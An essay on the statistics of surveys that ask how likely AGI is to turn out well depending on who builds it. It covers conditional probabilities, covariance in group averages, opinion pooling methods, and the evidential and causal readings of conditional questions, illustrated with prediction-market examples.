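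Naming more laboratories doesn't solve this. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 74% chance of building AGI first. If a respondent agreed with them and answered only for those three, her answers would be consistent with any overall probability in a 26-point range, depending on how likely she thought AGI from other developers was to be net positive.

Estimates of how AGI could go well sometimes have the same gap. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Colbourn (2023) asked people on the Effective Altruism Forum who were fairly optimistic about AGI which scenarios they had in mind. David Johnston replied with a 99% chance that people would make at least a minimal effort to keep AI controllable, a 65% chance that this would be enough, and a 70% chance that politics would then also produce an acceptable outcome, which multiply to 45%. He added that if the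 problem turned out to be harder, people might still solve it by investing more. The 45% is the joint probability of one route to a good outcome, so his overall probability should be higher.

The usual remedy is a residual category, such as "any other developer". The simplest version has two options. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes questions in which forecasters estimate the probability of one event twice, once supposing that another event happens and once supposing it doesn't. In its example, they estimated the chance that Alphabet would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025, first if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024 and then if it didn't. Exactly one of these two cases must occur. A developer survey could likewise ask about "a company" and "anyone other than a company".

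A residual category such as "any other developer" is hard to have an opinion about, because its meaning depends on what else is on the list. A Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, asks traders for the reason. One option is that something wonderful happens which no other option describes well, with a warning that its meaning may change if someone adds more options. Suppose a respondent thinks "any other developer" consists of two developers equally likely to build AGI, with conditional probabilities of 70% and 10%. She should answer 40%. If the organiser then lists the safer one by name, her answer for the residual category should fall to 10%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about either developer.

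If the organiser would rather leave out the residual category, they can reword the overall question: "Suppose that one of the developers above builds AGI. How likely is the outcome to be net positive?" The answer must then lie within the range of the answers for the listed developers. In the worked example, a respondent asked only about companies and states would answer 57/90, or 63%.

### Nationalised companies and joint projects

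If a government takes over a company shortly before the company's researchers complete AGI, some respondents will think of the developer as a company, some as a state and some as both. For the last group, the developer categories overlap, which violates the requirement that they be mutually exclusive.

| Who builds AGI | Futures | Good futures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private company | 40 | 24 |
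| A state laboratory | 40 | 24 |
| A nationalised company | 20 | 2 |
| Anyone | 100 | 50 |

A respondent with these beliefs who counts a nationalised company under both headings will find 60 company futures and 60 state futures, with 26 good ones in each group. She'll answer 43% for each, while her overall answer is 50%. She again fails the range test without having made a mistake, because the nationalised futures, which she fears most, lower both conditional answers. Her weights add up to 120%, and her two joint probabilities add up to 52% because she has counted the two good nationalised futures twice.

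Any rule that puts each case in exactly one category will prevent this. For example, an organiser could define the developer as whoever legally controls the system when it first meets the definition of AGI. Nationalised companies would then count as states. The respondent would answer 60% for companies and 26/60, about 43%, for states, and her overall 50% would fall between them. But her answer for states would combine two kinds of project that she feels very differently about. A separate option for nationalised companies would avoid that.

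Joint projects raise the same difficulty, but legal control may not resolve it, because the partners could share control. If the list names three laboratories, there are seven possible builders: each laboratory alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. Few respondents would have a distinct opinion about each. Adding one option for "two or more of these developers working together" keeps the options from overlapping, but its answer will average over quite different projects, as with any mixed category.

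### Several developers, or none

Even when the projects are separate, the scenarios can overlap if the question doesn't specify who develops AGI first. Kran's government item was conditional only on governments developing AGI, which could happen five years after companies had done so. Someone who expects both to develop it eventually would give each scenario a weight near 100%.

Adding "first" solves most of the problem, but near ties remain. These could be common because AGI is defined by performance across many tasks, and two laboratories might each reach human level on some of them before the other. The organiser needs either a rule for deciding who was first or another option, such as "several developers within six months of each other".

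Nobody might ever build AGI, so the law applies only if every question, including the overall one, assumes that somebody does. Suppose the respondent with conditional answers of 50% and 20% thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone ever builds AGI. If she takes the overall question to mean "How likely is it that someone builds AGI and it goes well?", she'll answer 0.4 × 0.41, or about 16%, which is below both of her conditional answers. Adding "nobody" to the list of developers doesn't help much if the baseline is a world without AGI, because a future without AGI would then be compared with itself and could hardly count as net-positive.

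The questions must also share their other assumptions. Jaynes warned that people who don't write down the assumptions behind each probability will sooner or later combine probabilities that rest on different information. This could happen with Kran's revised form, which included a statement about AGI developed "today". In the comments on his post, *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, one reader wrote that AGI today would probably have to come from a secret project, and that most groups able to run one, such as militaries, would take fewer precautions than average. The reader was therefore much more pessimistic about AGI today than about AGI in 80 years. Because the same person can give developers very different weights for the two dates, an overall answer for one date can't be checked against conditional answers for the other.

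### When the first builder doesn't settle the outcome

A complete and exclusive list of first builders satisfies the law, but the first builder may not determine the outcome. In the forum discussion that Colbourn started, Evan R. Murphy put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 20% if AGI is first built by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, all of which he regarded as relatively cautious. He wrote that the overall risk would stay that low if the laboratory could somehow prevent anyone else from building AGI afterwards. If it couldn't, or if a less cautious developer overtook it, he put the risk above 50% and perhaps as high as 75–90%. He was very unsure whether a leading laboratory could stop the others.

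Murphy's answer to "How likely is a catastrophe if one of these three is first?" should therefore be well above 20%. It is itself a weighted average, this time over what happens next. Taking 20% and 80% as round figures for his two cases,

P(catastrophe | cautious laboratory first) = P(it stops the others) × 0.2 + P(it doesn't) × 0.8.

If a cautious laboratory has an even chance of stopping the others, the risk when it is first is 50%. If it has a 10% chance, the risk is 74%. Suppose the risk is 80% when a less cautious developer is first. In the 10% case, the respondent's two conditional answers differ by only 6 points, although he thinks the first system built by a cautious laboratory would be far safer.

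Colbourn disputed the 20%, asking how laboratories whose models users could so easily trick into misbehaving would ever reach near-perfect alignment. Murphy replied that people training systems close to AGI would see ways to align them that outsiders can't. The result depends just as much on the chance of stopping other developers, which requires different qualities. A careful laboratory with no political influence might build a safe system but fail to stop a rival from building a dangerous one, while a less careful state might be able to shut its competitors down. A respondent could therefore give both developers the same probability for opposite reasons.

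## Does the rule survive when many people's answers are averaged?

Kran's averaging rule can also be read as a prediction about group means, since his comment on *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* refers to "the averages" of the answers. The rule works for one person if each conditional answer counts in proportion to its developer weight. Even with this weighting, a group's averages can be inconsistent with each other when every respondent's own answers are coherent.

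### Two coherent people with incoherent averages

Suppose only two people answer the survey, and both are sure that either a company or a state will build AGI. Anna expects a company to build it and trusts companies more than states, while Ben expects a state to build it and trusts states more.

| | Company's weight | State's weight | Good if a company builds it | Good if a state builds it | Overall |
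| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 30% | 90% | 78% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 78% |

Anna's overall probability is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78, and Ben's is the same with the developers swapped. But combining the averages in the bottom row gives (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60. The bottom row also fails the range test, because 78% is higher than both conditional figures. Anyone who saw only that row would suspect that the respondents had made a mistake or had a third, safer developer in mind.

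### Where the 18 points come from

Each developer contributes its joint probability, weight × conditional, to a respondent's overall answer. The average of these products usually differs from the product of the averages, and the difference is the covariance. To find it, take each respondent's weight minus the group's average weight, multiply by her conditional minus the group's average conditional, and average the results over respondents. For any developer,

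average of (weight × conditional) = average weight × average conditional + covariance.

Adding this up over all developers gives the average overall probability on the left, because the law of total probability holds for each person. On the right, the products of averages add up to the figure an analyst would calculate from the bottom row. So

average overall probability − overall probability calculated from the averages = sum of the covariances, one for each developer.

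For companies, Anna is 0.3 above average on both numbers and Ben is 0.3 below on both. Multiplying each person's two differences from the average gives 0.09, so the covariance is 0.09. The covariance for states is also 0.09, so the total is 0.18.

General optimism doesn't affect this gap. If a respondent raises all her conditional answers by 10 points, the changes cancel out because her weights still add up to 100%. With two developers, the gap is the covariance between the company's weight and how much safer the respondent thinks companies are than states. The gap therefore appears when respondents disagree both about who will win and about who is safer, and the two opinions are correlated.

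Respondents who give a developer a higher weight may well give it a higher conditional probability too. Someone impressed by a laboratory's researchers could expect them to be faster and more careful than their rivals, and people may also tend to believe that the developer they like will win. The opposite pattern is possible if one respondent thinks state projects are reckless and therefore quick, while another thinks they are cautious and therefore slow. If Anna and Ben swapped weights but kept their conditional answers, each would have an overall probability of 42%, and the averages of the weights and conditionals wouldn't change. The same four averages are therefore compatible with an overall figure of 42% or 78%.

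Anna and Ben are an extreme case. In a milder hypothetical case, the weights for each of two developers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the conditionals have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correlation between them is 0.3. Each covariance is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.015, so the gap is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03, or 3 points.

### Weighting each person's conditional answer

An analyst can close the gap by weighting each person's conditional answer by that person's own developer weight. Imagine that Anna and Ben each describe 100 equally likely futures, and the analyst puts all 200 together. A company builds AGI in 80 of Anna's futures and 20 of Ben's. Of those 100, 72 of Anna's and 6 of Ben's are good, so the group's conditional probability is

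(0.72 + 0.06) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.78.

It is also 78% for states, and the averaged weights now give the right overall figure: (0.5 × 0.78) + (0.5 × 0.78) = 0.78.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), trace this formula to Howard Raiffa and defend it with an example about a horse race. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, Fang thinks she probably didn't, and they then learn that she did. Daniel now has the better track record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. *Combining Evidence* (2022) gives a similar result for data in general, in which each expert's weight grows in proportion to how probable that expert thought the data were.

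The argument is less convincing for AGI. If a company builds it, Anna will have forecast the winner better, but that hardly shows she is the better judge of whether the outcome will be good. She might follow data-centre construction closely and know little about alignment.

The weighting also gives very little influence to people who think a developer is unlikely to win. Suppose nine of ten respondents give a small non-profit laboratory a 1% chance of building AGI, and a 40% chance of a good outcome if it does. The tenth gives it 21% and 95%. The plain average of the conditional answers is 45.5%, but the weighted average is 78.5%, because the tenth respondent contributes 21 of the 30 percentage points, or 70% of the weight. By the usual formula for unequal weights, the ten answers are about as informative as two equally weighted ones. Anyone who gives the laboratory no chance gets zero weight,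 even if they have studied its safety work for years.

### Medians

Analysts often prefer medians because a few extreme answers can shift a mean a lot. In Bensinger's survey, for instance, the means were about 10 points above the medians. But medians can break the rule even when the means follow it.

Suppose three respondents all think that a company and a state are equally likely to build AGI. One answers 90% for companies and 10% for states, another answers 10% and 90%, and the last answers 10% for both. Their overall probabilities are 50%, 50% and 10%. The means follow the rule, at about 37% for companies, for states and overall, because everyone gives the developers the same weights, which makes the covariances zero. The medians are 10% for both companies and states but 50% overall.

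Median weights needn't add up to 100% either, even if each respondent's weights do. If three respondents each give 80% to a different developer and 10% to each of the other two, every developer has a median weight of 10%, and the medians add up to 30%. This may be why the median probabilities of the six explanations for a catastrophe in Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey add up to between 70% and 83%.

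No alternative to the mean avoids this problem while treating each item separately. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) presents a theorem about methods that calculate the group's probability of an event only from the members' probabilities of that event, and that keep the members' probabilities when all of them agree. With more than two possibilities, the only such methods that always produce coherent results are weighted averages in which each person has the same weight for every event. The median meets both conditions but isn't a weighted average of this kind, so it sometimes produces incoherent results.

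### Missing answers

Skipped questions can distort even means. Suppose an optimist answers 90% for companies, states and AGI overall. A pessimist answers 30% for companies and 30% overall, but skips the question about states. The averages are 60% for companies, 90% for states and 60% overall. States look 30 points safer than companies, although neither respondent rated them higher.

In effect, the pessimist has a weight of one half for two questions and zero for the other. Dietrich and List warn that the pooled probabilities may be incoherent if people's weights vary between events, even for a sensible reason such as giving experts more weight in their own areas. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* likewise lists two requirements for simple averaging: every expert must be coherent and must answer every question.

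An analyst could use only complete sets of answers, but might lose many respondents. If the pessimist has given developer weights, the analyst can calculate the missing answer instead. With even weights it is (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.30) / 0.5 = 0.30. This becomes unreliable when the skipped developer has a small weight, because dividing by a small number magnifies any rounding error in the other answers. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) discusses a more general method, introduced by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, for finding a single coherent set of probabilities as close as possible to the experts' answers.

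Making every question compulsory can drive people away. One reader wanted to fill in Kran's form but abandoned it because several compulsory questions were ambiguous or asked for things the reader couldn't answer well. Finishing it would have meant knowingly giving answers that were probably wrong.

### Linear and geometric pools

Statisticians and philosophers have studied this problem for decades under the name of opinion pooling. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the early work in *Combining Probability Distributions*, which Dietrich and List still call the classic review.

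A linear pool is a weighted average of people's probabilities. It preserves sums, so the average joint probabilities for "company and good" and "state and good" add up to the average overall probability of "good". However, it doesn't commute with conditioning. Averaging people's conditional probabilities usually gives a different answer from averaging their joint probabilities and their probabilities of the condition, then calculating the conditional probability from those averages. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Albert Madansky that, for two people who both have nonzero weight, the two answers match only if the people agree on either how likely the condition is or the conditional probability itself. Anna and Ben disagree on both, so the two methods give different answers for them.

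A geometric pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The analyst lists the four possibilities: a good or bad outcome from a company, and a good or bad outcome from a state. For each one, the analyst multiplies the two respondents' probabilities and takes the square root (with n respondents, the nth root). The four results don't add up to 1, so the analyst divides each by their total.

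| Possibility | Anna | Ben | Square root of the product | Geometric pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company, good | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.208 | 0.331 |
| Company, bad | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.106 | 0.169 |
| State, good | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.208 | 0.331 |
| State, bad | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.106 | 0.169 |

The conditional probability of a good outcome is now 0.331/0.5, or about 66%, for each developer. Pooling Anna's 90% and Ben's 30% directly with the same formula also gives about 66%, so the order of pooling and conditioning no longer matters. Nor does it matter whether people pool before or after updating on new evidence, provided that they agree on its likelihood, meaning how probable the evidence would be under each possibility. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) showed that the geometric pool is the only formula with this property under certain technical conditions.

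The drawback of geometric pooling is that adding probabilities after pooling can give a different result from adding them before. Anna and Ben both gave an overall probability of 78%, but the pooled figure is 0.331 + 0.331, or about 66%. If the analyst had listed only two possibilities, good and bad, the pooled figure would have been 78%. The group's opinion of AGI would therefore depend on whether respondents were asked who built it.

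No formula has both properties, except one that adopts a single person's opinions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this conflict and reports a reply from Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek that a pool isn't any individual's belief, so it needn't behave like one. Dietrich, however, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), treats the group as an agent that must update on evidence as an individual would, and calls the failure to do so "a death penalty for the averaging rule". *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) takes the opposite view, that getting the same result whether people update before or after pooling isn't an attractive requirement when they start from different beliefs.

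The choice depends on what the pooled figure is for. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as the best way to combine their evidence. A survey report mainly needs to represent its respondents, and 66% is a poor representation of two people who both answered 78%, so the linear pool is the better choice.

Averaging can still hide something important. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) illustrates this with two professors who give probabilities for whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and for whether he is an extraterrestrial. Their full answers show that one professor is too unreliable to deserve any weight, but a linear pool of the residence answers can't reflect this. Similarly, Anna and Ben seem to agree in their overall answers, although they contradict each other about both developers.

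### What an analyst should publish

The plain mean of the conditional answers is the most useful headline figure for each developer, because it counts every respondent's answer equally on what would happen if that developer built AGI. Analysts should report the weighted figure beside it, along with the mean developer weights and the mean overall probability, so that readers can see how far the total calculated from the plain means differs from the mean overall probability, and why. If they also report medians, they should warn that these may not satisfy the rule. Each figure needs its number of respondents, and means intended for comparison should come from the same people.

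Averages can't show that Anna and Ben disagree, so the analyst should also show the spread of answers for each developer. The best solution is to publish each respondent's full set of answers without names, if the group is large enough to keep people anonymous. Bensinger's chart came close by plotting each person's two answers as a single point. It left out one respondent whose answers were ranges (10% to 50% and 10% to 90%), which a data file could have included.

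Kran's form had no question about developer weights, and weights inferred from its rounded answers would often be too inaccurate to support the weighted figures.

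## Is the respondent asked to learn who built AGI, or to imagine choosing who does?

Whether a respondent's answers should average to her overall probability depends on what "if" means in the question. So far, "if a company builds AGI" has meant "suppose you learned that a company had built it". The respondent considers only the futures in which a company builds AGI and estimates what share of them are good. This is the evidential reading, because she treats the builder's identity as evidence about the kind of future she is in.

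The same words can also mean "suppose someone intervened to make a company the builder". On this causal reading, she keeps all her futures, including those in which a state would have won, and works out how each would go if a company were the builder. Statisticians write P(good | company) for the evidential answer and P(good | do(company)) for the causal one. The LessWrong user philh puts the two questions more plainly in *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (2024): "in worlds where thing happens, does other-thing happen?" and "if I make thing happen, will other-thing happen?"

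The answers can be very different. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who takes the vitamin, suggest it might reduce the risk of death a little. A life insurer who knows only a customer's vitamin D level should use the 56% figure, while someone deciding whether to buy tablets should use the trial results.

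In Kran's form, "given that large companies develop AGI" could mean either learning that large companies built AGI or imagining choosing them to build it. His averaging rule needs the first, evidential reading, and even then it holds only with the right weights.

### What the winner's identity reveals

Suppose a respondent learns only that a state was the first to build AGI. Companies are currently ahead, so she will wonder what changed. Perhaps AGI took decades longer than most people expected, and governments had time to catch up. Perhaps a military crisis led one of them to take over the leading laboratories and continue their work in secret, or a treaty banned private development. Safety researchers would have had more time after a long delay and less in a crisis. Each explanation affects her probability of a good outcome, and would do so even if someone other than the state had built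 AGI.

If the respondent learned that an unusually cautious laboratory had built AGI first, she would also have some evidence that competition was mild or that regulators had slowed everyone down, because caution takes time. If she learned instead that it was a laboratory she had never heard of, she would infer that the work had gone on out of sight of outside researchers.

She should use all of this on the evidential reading but leave it out on the causal reading, because making a cautious laboratory the builder wouldn't make its competitors any less aggressive in the years before AGI.

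### An example with two kinds of world

Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and the respondent thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or racing. In careful worlds, developers take their time and A usually builds AGI first, while in racing worlds they cut corners and B usually does. She imagines 100 equally likely futures.

| World | Who builds AGI | Futures | Chance of a good outcome | Good futures |
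| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | A | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Careful | B | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Racing | A | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Racing | B | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Either | Anyone | 100 | 52% | 52 |

A builds AGI in 50 futures, and 41 of those are good, so her evidential answer for A is 82%. B builds it in the other 50, and 11 of those are good, so her answer for B is 22%. Since A and B are equally likely to build AGI, by the law of total probability the overall probability of a good future is the average of the two answers, 52%.

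To answer the causal question about A, she imagines A building AGI in all 100 futures. The 50 careful futures would give 45 good outcomes and the 50 racing futures would give 25, so her answer is 70%. If B built AGI in all 100, the careful futures would give 35 good outcomes and the racing futures 5, so her answer for B is 40%.

So the evidential answers differ by 60 points and the causal ones by 30. Half of the evidential gap arises because A tends to win in careful worlds, which are safer whoever wins, and not because of anything the developers do. Learning that A won raises the probability of a careful world from 50% to 80%, which raises A's figure from 70% to 82%. Learning that B won lowers that probability to 20%, which lowers B's figure from 40% to 22%. A legislator who mistook the evidential gap for the effect of replacing B with A would expect twice the actual benefit.

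The evidential answers can put the developers in the wrong order. Suppose A wins only 10% of careful worlds and 90% of racing ones, while the chances of a good outcome stay as they are in the table. The causal answers are still 70% for A and 40% for B, but the evidential answers become 54% and 64%. B now looks safer, although A is safer in both kinds of world. State projects could be in A's position if governments only take over AGI development in emergencies. Respondents might then give states a low figure because of the emergency, and readers might mistake that figure for a judgement on how states would run the project.

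### Why causal answers need not average to the overall answer

The causal answers in the example, 70% and 40%, average to 55%, three points above the overall 52%. The respondent's answers are consistent because having A build AGI instead of B adds 20 points in careful worlds and 40 in racing worlds, but A wins mostly in careful worlds, where the choice of builder matters less. She should expect 55% if a fair lottery chose the builder in every world.

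The gap depends on how much A's chance of winning in each kind of world differs from its average of 50%:

overall − average of causal answers = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03.

This is a covariance, like the one that separates a group's average overall probability from the figure calculated from its other averages, but taken over the worlds one person considers possible instead of over respondents. It would be zero if either A's advantage over B or A's chance of winning were the same in every kind of world.

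Causal answers can also fail the range test. Suppose careful and racing worlds are equally likely, and A builds AGI in every careful world and B in every racing one. A would give a 90% chance of a good outcome in careful worlds but only 10% in racing ones, while B would give 50% in both. The overall probability of a good outcome is then (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5), or 70%, yet the causal answer is 50% for each developer. An organiser who assumed the evidential reading would mark these answers as incoherent, although they follow from a consistent view in which each developer builds AGI in the worlds where it would do better than the other. The organiser has to know which reading the respondent used before treating a failed test as an error.

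### "If AGI is developed today"

One reader of Kran's revised form objected that the item about AGI developed "today" required conditioning on an event of "infinitesimal probability", and had no idea how to interpret it. The reader doubted that Kran was asking how well a secret government project would align an AGI. On the evidential reading, though, he was asking roughly that, because a secret project would be one of the likelier explanations if AGI appeared today with no public warning. Another reader answered on that basis.

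With such an improbable condition, the answer depends on the ratio between tiny probabilities. Suppose a respondent thinks there are 3 chances in a million that a secret military project completes AGI today, and 1 in a million that a public laboratory does so through a surprise breakthrough. She thinks a good outcome has a 10% chance if the military project builds it and a 50% chance if the laboratory does. Her answer should be (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5)/4, or 20%. If she swapped the two tiny probabilities, it would be 40%. Few people have any basis for telling 1 in a million from 3 in a million. If she gave AGI no chance of being completed today, the conditional probability would be undefined, because it would require dividing by zero.

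Kran may have wanted to know whether people thought current safety methods were good enough. That is closer to a causal question, and he could have asked it without the word "today": "Suppose that the next system from one of the leading public laboratories turns out to be AGI, and that safety methods and regulations are the same as now. How likely is it to be net beneficial?" This wording specifies how AGI arises, so respondents don't have to invent a scenario.

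A forecast from an AI model shows the same effect with a condition that is merely unlikely. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model gave about 62% if US legislation paused the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't. Taken causally, these figures would mean that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely. But the model put the chance of such a law at 1.5%, and its explanation was that Congress would probably pass one only after a great shock, which could itself involve a disaster. This is one forecast, and FutureSearch sells a product meant to avoid the problem, but the reasoning sensibly answers the evidential question.

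Developers with small weights raise the same difficulty. If a respondent gives a small non-profit laboratory a 1% chance of building AGI, then supposing that it did so means supposing that something strange happened to its larger rivals. Her evidential answer may mostly reflect what she thinks happened to them.

### Presidential nominees and prediction markets

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about the two readings in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. The price shows how likely traders as a group think the event is. A conditional market adds a condition, for instance by refunding every trade unless a particular candidate wins a nomination.

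Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, studied an early example from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money exchange at the University of Iowa. In February 1996 the exchange opened contracts on the Republican and Democratic shares of the presidential vote, conditional on who won the Republican nomination. One contract paid $1 times the Republican share if Bob Dole was the nominee, and nothing otherwise. Another paid $1 times the Democratic share on the same condition. The two shares add up to 1, so the pair paid exactly $1 if Dole was nominated. Their combined price was therefore the probability of his nomination, and dividing the Republican contract's price by it gave his expected vote share if nominated. Dividing a joint probability by a developer weight works in the same way.

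Prices put Bill Clinton ahead of Dole by an average of about 5 points until Dole's last serious rival withdrew on 13 March. Dole led on only one day, by 0.3 points. The other active candidates led Clinton by an average of about 1 point. Berg and Rietz concluded that traders knew Dole was weak and that Republicans could have used the prices to pick someone stronger. They suggested that a party could use such markets instead of primaries to identify its best candidate.

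Dole lost by 9.2 points, but this is little evidence of whether a different nominee would have done better, because the contracts on the others expired worthless. The conditions also weren't comparable. By 6 March, Dole's probability of nomination was above 90%, so another candidate could win the nomination only after a dramatic change, such as a collapse in Dole's support or an extraordinary surge in the rival's. Traders would have allowed for that in the price.

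The Iowa exchange offered similar contracts on the Democratic nominee in 2004. On 29 January, the two contracts for John Edwards cost 8.2 cents and 6.6 cents. He therefore had a 14.8% chance of nomination and an expected vote share of 8.2/14.8, or 55.4%, if he got it. John Kerry had a 68.6% chance and an expected share of 50.1%. A convention delegate who read the prices causally would have voted for Edwards. But there are at least three other explanations for his price, and each has a counterpart among AGI developers:

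- Edwards might have been able to win the nomination only if Southern Democrats became unusually enthusiastic, which would help any Democrat in November. Similarly, a careful laboratory might win only if public pressure had slowed the whole industry down.
- He might have been able to overtake Kerry only by proving to be an exceptional politician. A laboratory that came from behind might have to be exceptionally good, in ways that nobody could know when choosing whom to support.
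- He might have been likely to drop out if the party's prospects looked poor. A laboratory that would stop when its own tests gave alarming results would finish AGI mostly in worlds where AGI is easy to make safe.

One partial remedy was a further contract on whatever drove the selection, such as whether a candidate would drop out early. A survey could similarly ask for separate answers for careful and racing worlds. The respondent in the two-worlds example could then report the four chances of a good outcome. If she also gave the probability of each kind of world and of each winner within it, an analyst could calculate both her evidential and causal answers. This works only if the organiser knows which features of the world matter.

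A 2026 election shows how much the causal reading depends on assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes a scandal in Maine that raised the market probability of Graham Platner leaving the Democratic primary from 9% to 96% in a day. Over the same period, the probability that Democrats would win the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point gain by 0.87, the rise in the probability of his leaving, gives about 10 points, so Platner seemed to be lowering his party's chance of winning by that much compared with an unknown replacement.

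As Marginal Revolution notes, this assumes that the scandal changed the party's prospects mainly by making him more likely to leave. If it had also cost the party 2 points no matter who ran, his departure would have been worth 11 points instead of 9, and the estimate would be 11/0.87, or almost 13. The post recommends contracts that refund traders if the condition isn't met, and describes the probabilities they produce as exactly what a decision-maker needs. The refunds avoid the need to infer conditional probabilities from price movements, but they don't make those probabilities causal.

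### Dynomight and Robin Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets for decisions in 1999, and later named government by such markets "futarchy". In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, he listed this difficulty, which he called "decision selection bias", among the potential problems. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) separated the two readings using a presidential election, in which the risk of a nuclear attack given that Hillary Clinton has won can differ from the risk if someone makes her president. The blogger Dynomight made the argument in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) and again, more aggressively, in 2025.

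In the 2025 post's example, traders bet on Tesla's share price, conditional on whether the chair, Robyn Denholm, fires Elon Musk. The traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that Denholm hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would look more credible, and she might go on to damage Tesla to destroy his wealth. So the price conditional on firing him could be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though firing him would in itself raise the share price.

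Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that this can happen even when the market makes the decision and nobody's hidden motives matter. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads, but nobody knows yet which it is. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads. At the end, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the trades on the other. A is the better coin to flip on present knowledge, yet a trader should pay more for B. If people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the trader will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

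Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed B's true nature a day before the close. Until then, traders priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but by the close prices reflected the causal probabilities.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), agreed that prices in such cases are badly biased, but argued that this happens only when new information emerges after traders set the prices and someone then uses it to make the decision. He advised organisers to avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing a decision just before making it. If the right time for the decision is uncertain, organisers can hold a market at each possible moment and include "wait" as an option.

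Hanson also suggests randomisation in *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A system that adopts proposals according to market prices could randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though the estimates for adopting one could still be biased. One commenter replied that the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random, since most rejected proposals would still be rejected for ordinary reasons. Another objection, raised in the discussion under *No, Futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, is that such schemes work only for people who agree to take part, so someone worried that Apple might sue him can't make Apple decide at random.

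Hanson and Dynomight disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that the bias exists and that random decisions can remove it, but they disagree about how often it matters and how much must be given up to avoid it. Hanson considers large distortions rare, while Dynomight would treat conditional prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to view sceptically. When Dynomight asked whether Hanson was claiming that prices generally converge to causal probabilities, Hanson replied that they converge to the most profitable version of the conditional, and that this is the one to use in decisions. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is more hostile to the whole idea, arguing that its supporters confuse markets that predict events with markets that influence them.

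Hanson's reply gives little reassurance for a survey about AGI, because his remedies aren't available. No one will decide who builds AGI at an announced moment, using only what the respondents knew, and no one will assign AGI projects by lottery. Instead, as Hanson warns against, who builds it will depend on choices that investors, engineers and governments make over years, while they keep learning things the respondents didn't know.

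### Which reading to use

The evidential reading suits forecasting. Someone who wants to know how worried to be when a particular laboratory pulls ahead should take into account everything its lead reveals. These are also the answers that an analyst can combine with developer weights and check against the overall probability. Suitable wording would be:

"Suppose you learn only that Laboratory A was the first to build AGI. Take into account whatever you would infer from this about how events unfolded, including how soon AGI arrived and how intense the competition was. How likely is the outcome to be net positive?"

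For a choice between developers, the causal reading is better. The person choosing is already in a careful world or a racing one, and her preference for A won't change which. The wording has to stop respondents from drawing conclusions from A's victory:

"Suppose Laboratory A is the first to build AGI, through pure luck. Don't change your beliefs about when AGI will arrive, how intense the competition will be, how secret the work will be or what the law will require. How likely is the outcome to be net positive?"

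In the two-worlds example, the answers would be 82% to the forecasting question and 70% to the one about luck.

Some philosophers think that people should use conditional probabilities even when making choices, a view called evidential decision theory. A philanthropist who accepts this view should condition on "I fund A", which she controls, rather than on "A wins", so she still shouldn't use the 82%. Her decision to fund A is very weak evidence about whether the world is careful or racing, so she would end up close to the causal answer.

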